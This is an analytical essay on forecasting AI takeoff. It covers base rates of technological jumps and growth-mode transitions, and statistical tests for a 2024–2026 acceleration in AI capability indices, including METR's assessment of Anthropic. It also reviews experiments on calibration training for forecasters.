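AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and helped start the modern boom in AI, was only a few years ahead of the trend in error rates, although AI Impacts had just two years of earlier results to compare it with. The rating of the best chess program rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out on the graph. Grace notes that two AI trends are too few to show whether AI differs from other technologies. Both series also end before the large language models of the 2020s.

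Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis. Deaths fell steeply around the time of its introduction, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have used it widely. Penicillin doesn't seem to have worked much better than the previous drug, though it was far less unpleasant to take.

A trend's rate can change sharply without a jump, as happened with the land-speed record. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, its annual rise went from 1.8 miles an hour to 164, yet no single record was ten years ahead of a straight line through all of them. Grace found a sharp change of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump of 1987 and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. Grace calls this a quick observation that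 needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a sign that more fast progress is coming. It also means that claims of a lasting speed-up, such as METR's estimate for Anthropic, have more precedents among these trends than claims of a huge one-off jump.

### Turning the counts into a base rate

A forecaster needs a denominator to turn the count of 14 large, robust jumps into a probability. AI Impacts reports rates per year and per new data point, averaged over trends, and the two rates give very different chances of at least one such jump in a decade.

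| Rate | All trends | Chance in a decade | Trends that jumped at least once | Chance in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per year | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2% | 2% |
| Per new data point, with 20 in the decade | 1.4% | 25% | 4.9% | 63% |

The 1% figure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, and the 25% figure is 1 − 0.986²⁰. Both are based on the same jumps, but they differ because the two average rates imply a new data point only about every 14 years. At that pace, 20 data points represent nearly three centuries of progress.

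Counting by data points makes sense if each new record is a separate attempt that might turn out to be extraordinary. AI companies release new models every few months, so they make many attempts in a decade. But many releases are small improvements, and dividing one advance into 20 steps doesn't make a jump more likely, so 25% is probably too high. The 1% figure could be too low, because a year of AI research now involves far more work than a year of progress on most of the older technologies did.

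Even a rate per year depends on when the count starts. When AI Impacts pooled the years of all its trends, the rate was only about 0.02% a year, because some series begin thousands of years ago and have almost no early data.

Measuring jumps in years ahead of trend causes another problem. If a measure grows by 1% a year, a result a century ahead of trend is 2.7 times better than expected. If it doubles every year, the result would have to be about 10³⁰ times better. Fast-growing AI measures can therefore hardly ever produce a jump that AI Impacts would call large, but much smaller jumps could still have serious consequences. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* argues that a lead of just four years in nuclear weapons would have given a country a decisive strategic advantage.

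### How the selection of cases affects the rates

People suggested most of these technologies because they already suspected a jump. AI Impacts therefore treats its rates as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The bound is loose partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside that period.

In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid selecting for sudden jumps. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors had no reason to favour such jumps. After reading briefly about each, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, or 24% of the sample. He then assumed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' tests for a large, robust jump, which left 4 of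 50, or 8%.

That assumption has some support. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had already studied eight of the 50 technologies and found large, robust jumps in three. But Sempere relied on his own quick judgements instead of measured trends, and he suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps.

Sempere's yearly rate of big jumps also depended on when he started counting. The average wait for a big jump was 1,055 years when he counted from the first mention of each technology, a rate of about 0.1% a year. But the average wait was 88 years when he left out printing and started no earlier than 1750, a rate of about 1% a year.

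Another commenter thought that such counts had almost no bearing on the risks from AI. The commenter argued that researchers can make almost anything look continuous with enough hindsight and enough variables, and that it would be better to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups. Large ships, for example, may have developed gradually in Europe but appeared suddenly to the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not treated jumps as gradual, and that he had counted wartime radar, for instance, as a discontinuity even though it went through several versions.

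The commenter is right that a gradual curve known only to specialists gives nobody else a warning. But counting surprises rather than sudden jumps would require records of what people expected at the time, which neither study collected.

### Ships that jump on one curve but not on another

The Royal Navy's largest warships grew from about 1,500 tons in 1637 to 8,900 in 1876, by an old measure of cargo capacity. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) first assumes that growth was linear until 1804 and exponential after that. On that assumption, eleven ships were between 10 and 77 years ahead of the trend.

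They then tried a hyperbola, a curve that rises more and more steeply and reaches infinity at a fixed date. It suited the data because 1/tonnage³ had fallen in roughly a straight line. If extended, that line would reach zero in about 1869, making tonnage infinite. No warship was ten years ahead of the hyperbola.

Part of this result follows from the shape of the curve. If the curve predicts ships of any size by 1869, a ship built in 1860 can't be more than nine years early, however large it is. The ironclad HMS *Warrior*, completed around then, was 77 years ahead on the first assumption and nine years ahead on the second.

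The *Great Eastern*, a passenger ship launched in 1858, was about six times larger by volume than any other ship of its time. It was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend for warships and 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic trend. Sempere used a simpler method in *Discontinuous Progress*, counting the 41 years until another ship first exceeded its length in 1899.

A hyperbola fitted two centuries of data on ship size well, but it failed as a forecast because it predicted infinitely large ships in 1869. AI forecasters also have to choose between exponential and hyperbolic curves, because the feedback loop in AI research could make growth roughly hyperbolic for a while. Someone who expected exponential growth would then count several jumps where someone who expected hyperbolic growth would count none.

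### Single features and overall performance

AI Impacts also sorted its measures by how closely they matched the purpose of the technology. Features, such as the size of a ship, are desirable but aren't the main purpose, while performance measures, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, come closer to it. These counts include jumps that were not robust.

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps | Jumps per trend | Jumps of 100 years or more |
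|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features of products | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Performance of products | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 0 |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 4 |

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that progress is smooth on measures people care about a lot, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. People care less about most single features, which leaves room for sudden jumps. The ship *Great Eastern* was a jump in size, but it lost money for years and apparently never filled its holds. Nuclear weapons were a jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found, on weak evidence, no clear improvement in the cost of explosive power.

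The difference between the groups is probably smaller than it appears in the table. Features are easier to measure, so jumps in them are easier to find. Some of the feature trends also overlap, and a single tall tower could count in four of them. Only six trends measured the performance of products.

In AI forecasts, a score on one benchmark resembles a feature, while general capability, such as the amount of useful intellectual work a system can do for a given cost, is much closer to overall performance. Many companies spend heavily to improve general capability, so by AI Impacts' reasoning it should advance fairly smoothly.

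A commenter under Sempere's post objected that an average can hide what matters, because a jump in any one strategically important ability could matter on its own. If there were 20 such abilities, each with an independent 1% chance of a large jump in a decade, the chance of at least one would be 18%. A better model usually improves at many things together, so the chances are not independent and the total would be lower. The ability that matters most for takeoff is probably AI research, which developers care about a great deal, so the argument for smooth progress applies to it too. General capability therefore seems the better comparison for most takeoff claims, and the high jump rate for product features shouldn't be applied to them.

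### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson used a much smaller reference class, the times when the world economy moved to a faster rate of growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Most of the early estimates come from guesses about population. His preferred model has three periods of steady exponential growth, which he calls modes.

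| Mode | Time for output to double | Speed compared with the previous mode | Doublings of output so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | More than 9.2 |

The 6.3 years is the rate that the model expects industry to reach eventually. When Hanson wrote, output was doubling about every 15 years.

If a fourth growth mode were faster by a similar factor, output would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson found the timing harder to estimate. If each mode lasts a similar number of doublings, the next one should have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of extending the pattern gave dates between 2067 and 2120. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he forecast that within a century or so the economy would shift, in less than five years, to doubling every month or faster.

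Hanson tested the method by using only data up to 1900 to predict growth in the 20th century. Output actually grew 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry 40 years too late. A simpler model, which added four exponential curves together, predicted 35-fold.

The simpler model also fitted the whole history almost as well as the preferred one, but it gave a much wider range for the doubling time of output in the next mode, from under three weeks to four years. The narrow range of one to two weeks therefore depends heavily on the choice of model. A later version of the paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

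Any base rate drawn from only two completed transitions is unreliable, and it also depends on whether transitions are counted per year or per doubling of output. Two transitions in two million years is a rate of one in a million per year. Output doubled about 26 times over the three modes, which gives one transition for every 13 doublings. Hanson's reasoning supports counting by doublings, because he thinks a new mode may become possible only when the economy reaches a certain size.

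Some economists doubt that there were separate growth modes. Roodman (2020) fitted a single model of randomly varying growth to world output since 10,000 BC. Most of the data fell close to the middle of the model's predictions, although growth was faster in the 19th century, and steadier in recent decades, than the model predicted. If one process has driven growth throughout, there were no transitions to count, just as the warships made no jumps relative to the hyperbola. But in a discussion under *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who had modelled the same history thought the data were so bad that elaborate mathematics might add little to verbal argument.

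### Which forecasts each class supports

AI Impacts' jumps are the better class for a forecast that one particular measure of AI will suddenly rise far above its trend. Such jumps have happened, so a forecaster can't assign them a probability of zero. But jumps of a century or more are uncommon, even among technologies that people picked because they expected to find jumps. For a broad measure of capability, a sensible starting estimate is nearer to 1% than 25% per decade. A forecaster who gives a much higher chance needs specific evidence, such as a threshold that AI systems are about to cross. The starting estimate doesn't cover jumps of a few years, because AI Impacts counted only jumps of ten years or more.

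Hanson's reference class supports a different forecast. If his growth modes are real, the world economy could one day grow a hundred times faster than it does now. This could happen without any measure of AI departing from its past trend, because a small sector that has long been growing fast can become large enough to determine the economy's overall growth rate. Hanson's data describe the entire economy, so they don't support the idea that a single project would pull ahead of the rest.

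Neither class contains a precedent for the self-improving system Yudkowsky describes, but a record of bridges, ships and farming would look the same whether or not such a system is possible.

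## Trend extrapolation and statistical tests for a break in AI progress

Forecasters can also test whether AI progress has sped up by comparing new results with AI's past trend. No technology follows its trend exactly, so they need to know how large the usual departures are. Researchers measure these with hindcasts, in which they forecast from the data available at a past date and compare the forecast with what happened.

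### How well past trends predicted the cost of technologies

Most hindcasts test one of two rules. Under Moore's law, in its general form, the cost of a technology falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) reports that the two rules roughly tied for first place when Béla Nagy and his colleagues compared them with several others in 2013. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. The two rules usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. When production grows exponentially, they make almost the same forecast, so production figures add little.

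Farmer and Lafond collected 66 cost series, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, covering chemicals, energy, computer hardware, genomics, household goods and food. They kept the 53 technologies whose costs had fallen at a statistically significant rate. For every possible starting year, they used the five most recent yearly changes to forecast later costs. This gave 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. A single formula described the spread of the forecast errors for all 53 technologies, at short and long horizons.

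Some of the trends broke, but Farmer and Lafond found that the breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. The price of a watt of solar capacity fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. From the record of the other technologies, they estimated a roughly 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Experts did worse in at least one case, underestimating the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

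The choice of technologies makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 series whose costs had not clearly fallen, judging this from the whole series, including years that the hindcasts treated as the future. Nuclear power, which became more expensive, was one of the 13. A forecaster at the time could not have known which trends would last. The results therefore apply to technologies that kept improving, and can't show that AI will be one of them.

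### How large an ordinary error is

Farmer and Lafond treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. Shocks accumulate, so an unusually large drop in one year lowers the cost in all later years. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest log cost and adds the drift for each year ahead, instead of fitting a line to all the past data and expecting the cost to return to it.

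If the yearly shocks have a standard deviation of *K*, and the forecaster estimates the drift from *m* past years, the forecast for *τ* years ahead has this error variance:

variance = *K*² × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* inside the brackets comes from the shocks that will accumulate before the forecast date. The *τ*²/*m* comes from error in the estimated drift, which matters more for longer forecasts and less with more years of past data.

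Suppose *K* is 0.2 and the forecaster uses ten years of data to forecast three years ahead. The variance is 0.04 × (3 + 0.9) = 0.156, so the standard deviation is about 0.395 log units. Two standard deviations are 0.79, and *e*^0.79 is about 2.2. A cost up to 2.2 times lower than forecast is therefore within the ordinary range and is no evidence that the trend has broken. In practice the forecaster also has to estimate *K* from the same ten years, which multiplies the variance by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), here 9/7, and widens the range to a factor of about 2.4. Farmer and Lafond also found that good years tend to follow good years, which widens the range further.

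The formula also implies that a change of rate is harder to detect than a jump. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were noisier, and a technology with a *K* of 0.2 typically improved by about 0.24 log units a year, which is a fall in cost of about 21%. If its pace doubled, it would be 0.72 log units ahead of the old trend after three years, within the ordinary range of 0.79, and would leave that range only after about four years. A jump worth ten years of progress, the smallest that AI Impacts counts, would be 2.4 log units and would stand out at once.

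### Putting AI models and tests on one scale

Costs come in dollars, but AI ability has no such unit. Researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. A benchmark that is too hard for one generation of models is often too easy for the next, so no single test covers a long period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many benchmarks together. They gave each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability:

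expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is 1, a model scores 73% when its capability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below.

Two models that took different tests can be compared through a model that took both. Suppose one model scores 88% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one. It is two units above the easy test and one unit below the hard test, so the tests are three units apart. A second model that scores 73% on the easy test is one unit above that test, and a third that scores 50% on the hard test is level with that one. The third model is therefore two units more capable than the second.

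Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, without using the models' release dates or the amount of computing power that went into them. The capability of the best models still rose in nearly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI, the research organisation where Ho works, publishes an updated version with larger units, called the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores about 150.

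One number can't describe everything a model does. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on a benchmark that used images. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores.

Ho and colleagues also used the scale to forecast the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a set success rate. Capability on the scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Extending the straight-line trend to October 2028 gave a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They call this forecast naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Slower growth in computing power could slow the trend, and AI that helps with AI research could speed it up.

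### How soon a test could detect a faster pace

Ho and colleagues used simulations to find out how much data it would take to detect an acceleration in AI progress. They generated benchmark scores for a simulated series of models in which progress suddenly became two, four or eight times as fast. Then they fitted a line with one bend to the best models' estimated capability. If the slope after the bend was more than a set multiple of the slope before it, they counted an acceleration.

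With moderate noise, the test detected a doubled pace within two to three months when all the models had sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the moderate level made detection take about four times as long, while an eightfold acceleration was only slightly easier to detect than a doubling. Detecting the same change in yearly costs would take years because there is only one new number a year, whereas AI companies release many models and test each on several benchmarks.

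The test also raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace had not changed, it detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period. Even if the test caught every real doubling, an alarm would be only 1/0.38, or about 2.6, times as likely with a doubling as without one. In that case, an alarm would raise a 20% estimate of the chance of a doubling to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

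In their simulations, progress followed a straight line before and after the change. Real progress may vary more randomly, as costs do in Farmer and Lafond's random walk model. If so, a run of lucky shocks would look like a change of rate, and false alarms would be more common than the simulations suggest.

### The evidence for a break in 2024

On the real data, the test placed a bend in April 2024. Capability rose by 0.352 units per year before that date and by 0.689 units per year afterwards. The later rate was 1.95 times the earlier one, just below the ratio of 2 that would have counted as an acceleration. Several other analyses found something similar.

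| Analysis | Measure | Date of the change | Slower pace | Faster pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Common capability scale | April 2024 | 0.352 a year | 0.689 a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI, data from December 2021 | Epoch Capabilities Index | April 2024 | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year | 1.9 |
| Epoch AI, split by type of model | Epoch Capabilities Index | September 2024 | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | 2.3 |
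| METR, as given by Ho and colleagues | Time horizon | 2024 | Doubles in 7 months | Doubles in 4 months | 1.75 |
| Epoch AI | Time horizon | October 2024 | | | 1.4 |

The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. OpenAI released the first ones, o1-mini and o1-preview, in September 2024. Epoch AI warns that its figures from before 2023 are highly uncertain, and the estimate of the earlier, slower pace relies partly on them. The date of the change is also less precise than it appears in the table. A fit using a line with one bend dates it to April 2024, months before those models came out, while Epoch AI's other fit assumes that the change coincided with their release.

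Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for a break more thoroughly. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write code for unusual machine-learning tasks. For each measure, it compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola like the one that had fitted the growth of warships. The researchers fitted every curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. This method favors curves that predict well, because a flexible curve can fit old data closely and still forecast badly.

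On three of the four measures, a single straight line predicted worse than curves that allowed for faster progress. The best predictor overall used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so the data contained both a one-off jump and a change of rate. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures, and the researchers concluded that they could not determine a precise growth rate.

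The WeirdML V2 index showed no acceleration. The benchmark gives a model only five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and AI companies had not focused their recent training on that kind of work. The index also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to reveal a break reliably. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, so companies can train models by trial and error. Other abilities may not have sped up as much.

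### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In 2026 METR looked for a more recent change in the rate of progress at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mainly for data analysis.

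The published estimate depends on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that other companies might tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

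METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the cause. It also thought factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders can check little of this because the redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published index. He may be right, but METR also writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.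 One member of METR's team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

### Rival explanations of the data from Anthropic

Different combinations of a one-time jump and a break in the trend can fit the same data points. Mowshowitz notes that observers who look only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, with the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at the old pace. METR's data included unreleased models, and a single jump no longer fits when those are counted. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026), redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and agreed, but found that a jump at Mythos followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. A jump there is plausible because Mythos belongs to a larger family of models than Anthropic's earlier ones. Part of the 1.9 could then be a one-off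 gain.

There is also a dispute about whether this break is new. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist responded to METR's report by looking at each company separately (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025, and the best models in the industry did not speed up twice. The break at Anthropic might therefore reflect the same change in training methods, a year later.

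This would help explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when all developers are counted, because the earlier period would already include OpenAI's faster progress. It is also compatible with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. But the explanations imply different future rates of progress. If a new training method raised the pace, progress should settle at the new rate, whereas if AI's own contribution raised it, the pace should keep increasing as AI takes on more of the research.

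Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI is speeding up the work but disputes how much of the acceleration it explains. He separates the computing power used to train a final model, which METR had examined, from the computing power researchers use for experiments. In one simple model he uses, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × experimental computing power^0.45. If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its experimental computing power to keep up, progress becomes twice as fast, and labour accounts for only 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

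Doubling the pace of AI progress through better algorithms alone would require their contribution to more than double. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms contributed about 0.3 of the 0.55 units by which capability rose each year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. If growth in computing power contributed the other 0.25 units and continued to do so, doubling the total to 1.1 would require 0.85 units from algorithms, almost three times as much as before. This is only a rough guide because the estimate of 0.3 is so uncertain.

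### Whether AI capability has a scale at all

All these comparisons of pace assume that a point on the index means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has this property. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same increase in temperature as a rise from 20 to 30, but nothing guarantees that equal steps on a benchmark or index are equal steps in ability. The measures are more reliable for ranking models than for determining how much better one is than another.

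If a scale has no fixed units, anyone can bend or straighten a curve by relabelling its axis. The hypothetical models below are released one per year, and all three scales rank them in the same order.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 |
| Gains above 30 count half | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Score doubles with every 10 original points | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |

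The pace doubles after year 3 on the original scale and stays constant on the next, while growth on the last scale is explosive. The two best-known graphs of AI progress differ in a similar way. Capability on Epoch AI's index rises roughly in a straight line, while the time horizon rises exponentially, and Lewis considers them essentially the same graph with different axes. If the time horizon were the true scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier AI progress combined.

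The spacing between models in the index comes from the S-shaped formula that converts scores into capability. Other curves fit benchmark scores about as well and would space the models differently. Lewis considers this a relatively minor problem for the overall picture. Replacing each model's score with its rank removes all information about spacing, yet the ranks and scores still have a correlation of about 0.97.

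A larger problem is that designers write new benchmarks to separate current models from those expected soon, so a change in test design could look like a change in AI progress. If progress slowed while new benchmarks measured ever narrower ranges of ability, small improvements would produce large rises in score. Using the formula to distinguish this from real progress requires assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, which Lewis doubts.

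Lewis also warns that the acceleration in 2024 may have appeared in both the index and the time horizon because the two share an artefact. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence of a real acceleration. Suppose each measure is 2.6 times as likely to show an acceleration when there is a real one as when there isn't. If their errors were independent, the two results together would favour a real acceleration by a factor of nearly 7, but if they had the same source of error, the factor would be only 2.6.

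The best reply is that any relabelling has to apply to every model and can't change how long a developer took to get from one level to another. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI went from 1.77 with GPT-4o in May 2024 to 2.16 with o1-mini four months later. Anthropic took eight months to go from 1.81 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 2.22 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. OpenAI covered almost the same range in half the time, whatever units the scale uses. Comparisons like this don't require the scale to have equal steps, though a single one proves little because each score is uncertain.

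If the bend in OpenAI's curve came only from a distortion of the axis, Anthropic's curve should have bent at the same score. By nostalgebraist's account, Anthropic's curve did not bend in 2024, and by early 2025 Anthropic's models had passed through the range where OpenAI's had sped up. A distortion of the axis alone therefore can't explain both curves, though differences in how well particular benchmarks suit each company's models still might.

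This reply doesn't justify the exact figure of 1.9. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, and the two periods cover different parts of the scale, so the ratio depends on how the index spaces them. The data support the claim that Anthropic's progress departed from its earlier trend more strongly than the claim that its pace doubled.

### Checking the record of measurements

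Scores can also change after publication. According to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*, Anthropic used 11 evaluations to score Claude Opus 4.8, down from 25 for earlier launches. Older models' scores shifted slightly, apparently because Anthropic had recalculated them from the smaller set. If all the evaluations were independent and equally informative, cutting their number from 25 to 11 would increase the random error by about 50%. This matters because noise had the strongest effect on how quickly Ho and colleagues' test could detect a change.

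Benchmarks add more noise when models score close to the maximum, and METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated in this way. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, an error of one percentage point shifts the estimated capability by 0.04 units when a model scores 50%, but by about 0.34 units when it scores 97%. A few wrongly marked answers could therefore shift the estimate for a model near the top of the scale by the equivalent of several months of progress.

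A careful forecaster would save dated copies of the scores, list the benchmarks behind each one, and repeat any statistical test for a break on a fixed set of benchmarks. If the break disappears, it came from changes in which benchmarks were included. Published summaries often lack the data needed for this check, and outsiders can't do it for METR's results on unreleased models.

### From a break to a takeoff

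If the pace of progress doubled and stayed doubled, models would eventually be far ahead of the old trend without any jump. On METR's graph, dprkay gives the new trend at Anthropic as 29 index points a year, which would make the old one about 15. After a year at the new pace, the models would be 14 points ahead of the old trend, which is about eleven months of progress at the old rate. Getting ten years ahead would take about eleven years, and no single model would have produced that lead.

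A feedback loop that produced a takeoff would make the pace of progress keep rising, but it would take time to tell this apart from a steady new pace. For example, the index could keep gaining 29 points a year, or it could start at that pace and double it every year.

| Time since the start | Gain at a steady pace | Gain if the pace doubles yearly | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.3 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
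| 6 months | 14.5 | 17.3 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 29.0 | 41.8 | 12.8 |

Epoch AI's interval for Google's Gemini 3 Pro spanned nearly seven points, from 151.5 to 158.4. Six months of data would therefore leave the question largely open, while a year should settle it if the tests remain reliable. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but this is weaker evidence than observing a pace that keeps rising.

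Even a steepening curve would not show that a takeoff in Bostrom's, Christiano's or Davidson's sense had begun, because no score on the index corresponds to human-level ability, a doubling of world output or the automation of a given share of work. How much AI research AI can do without people is more direct evidence of a feedback loop. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

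## Experiments on calibration training

Forecasters must still turn even good measurements of AI progress into probabilities, and people are often too confident when they do. Calibration training is meant to correct this. Trainees answer many questions, say how sure they are of each answer, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. Nobody can practise on takeoffs, so the training helps takeoff forecasters only if what they learn on other questions carries over.

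### How quickly people learn from feedback

*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports two experiments that trained 24 people in total. In the first, participants gave probabilities for 200 general-knowledge answers in each of 11 sessions and received detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The second experiment, with only three sessions, showed the same pattern. About a third of the participants had used probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training.

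The improvement spread modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff could not explain why. People may have learned a simple correction, such as lowering all their probabilities a little. They could learn that from one round of feedback, but it would help only on tasks where they made the same mistake.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal), participants made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions, and feedback about their calibration improved it. *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination* (Stone and Opel, 2000) found that feedback on people's own performance made them less overconfident. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two much larger experiments,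 with 610 and 871 people. Participants chose the larger of two cities and said how confident they were. One group learned whether each answer was right, and another also received a score for each answer and regular summaries of its over- or underconfidence, but neither group's calibration improved.

### A one-hour course in a forecasting tournament

The largest trials took place in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency for American intelligence, ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 2012. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to a short course or no course.

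Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the tournament's first two years, which covered 199 questions. The two training courses each took about 45 minutes. The probability course taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates, extrapolate trends and watch for overconfidence. The scenario course taught them to imagine more possible futures and to avoid predicting too much change.

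*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores over all four years, counting only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year. It used the original Brier score, which adds up the squared errors for every possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score of the formula (*p* − *o*)², so a forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

| Year and course | Untrained people | Trained people | Untrained score | Trained score | Improvement |
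|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability | 152 | 119 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario | 152 | 113 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% |
| 2, combined | 194 | 205 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3, combined | 116 | 97 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4, combined | 131 | 102 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The gains are modest, but they lasted for months after less than an hour of teaching. In the third year, trained forecasters made an average of 4.3 forecasts per question and untrained ones made 1.9, and this extra effort accounted for part of the difference in accuracy. For the first two years, Mellers and colleagues found that the benefit remained after they adjusted for how early and how often people forecast.

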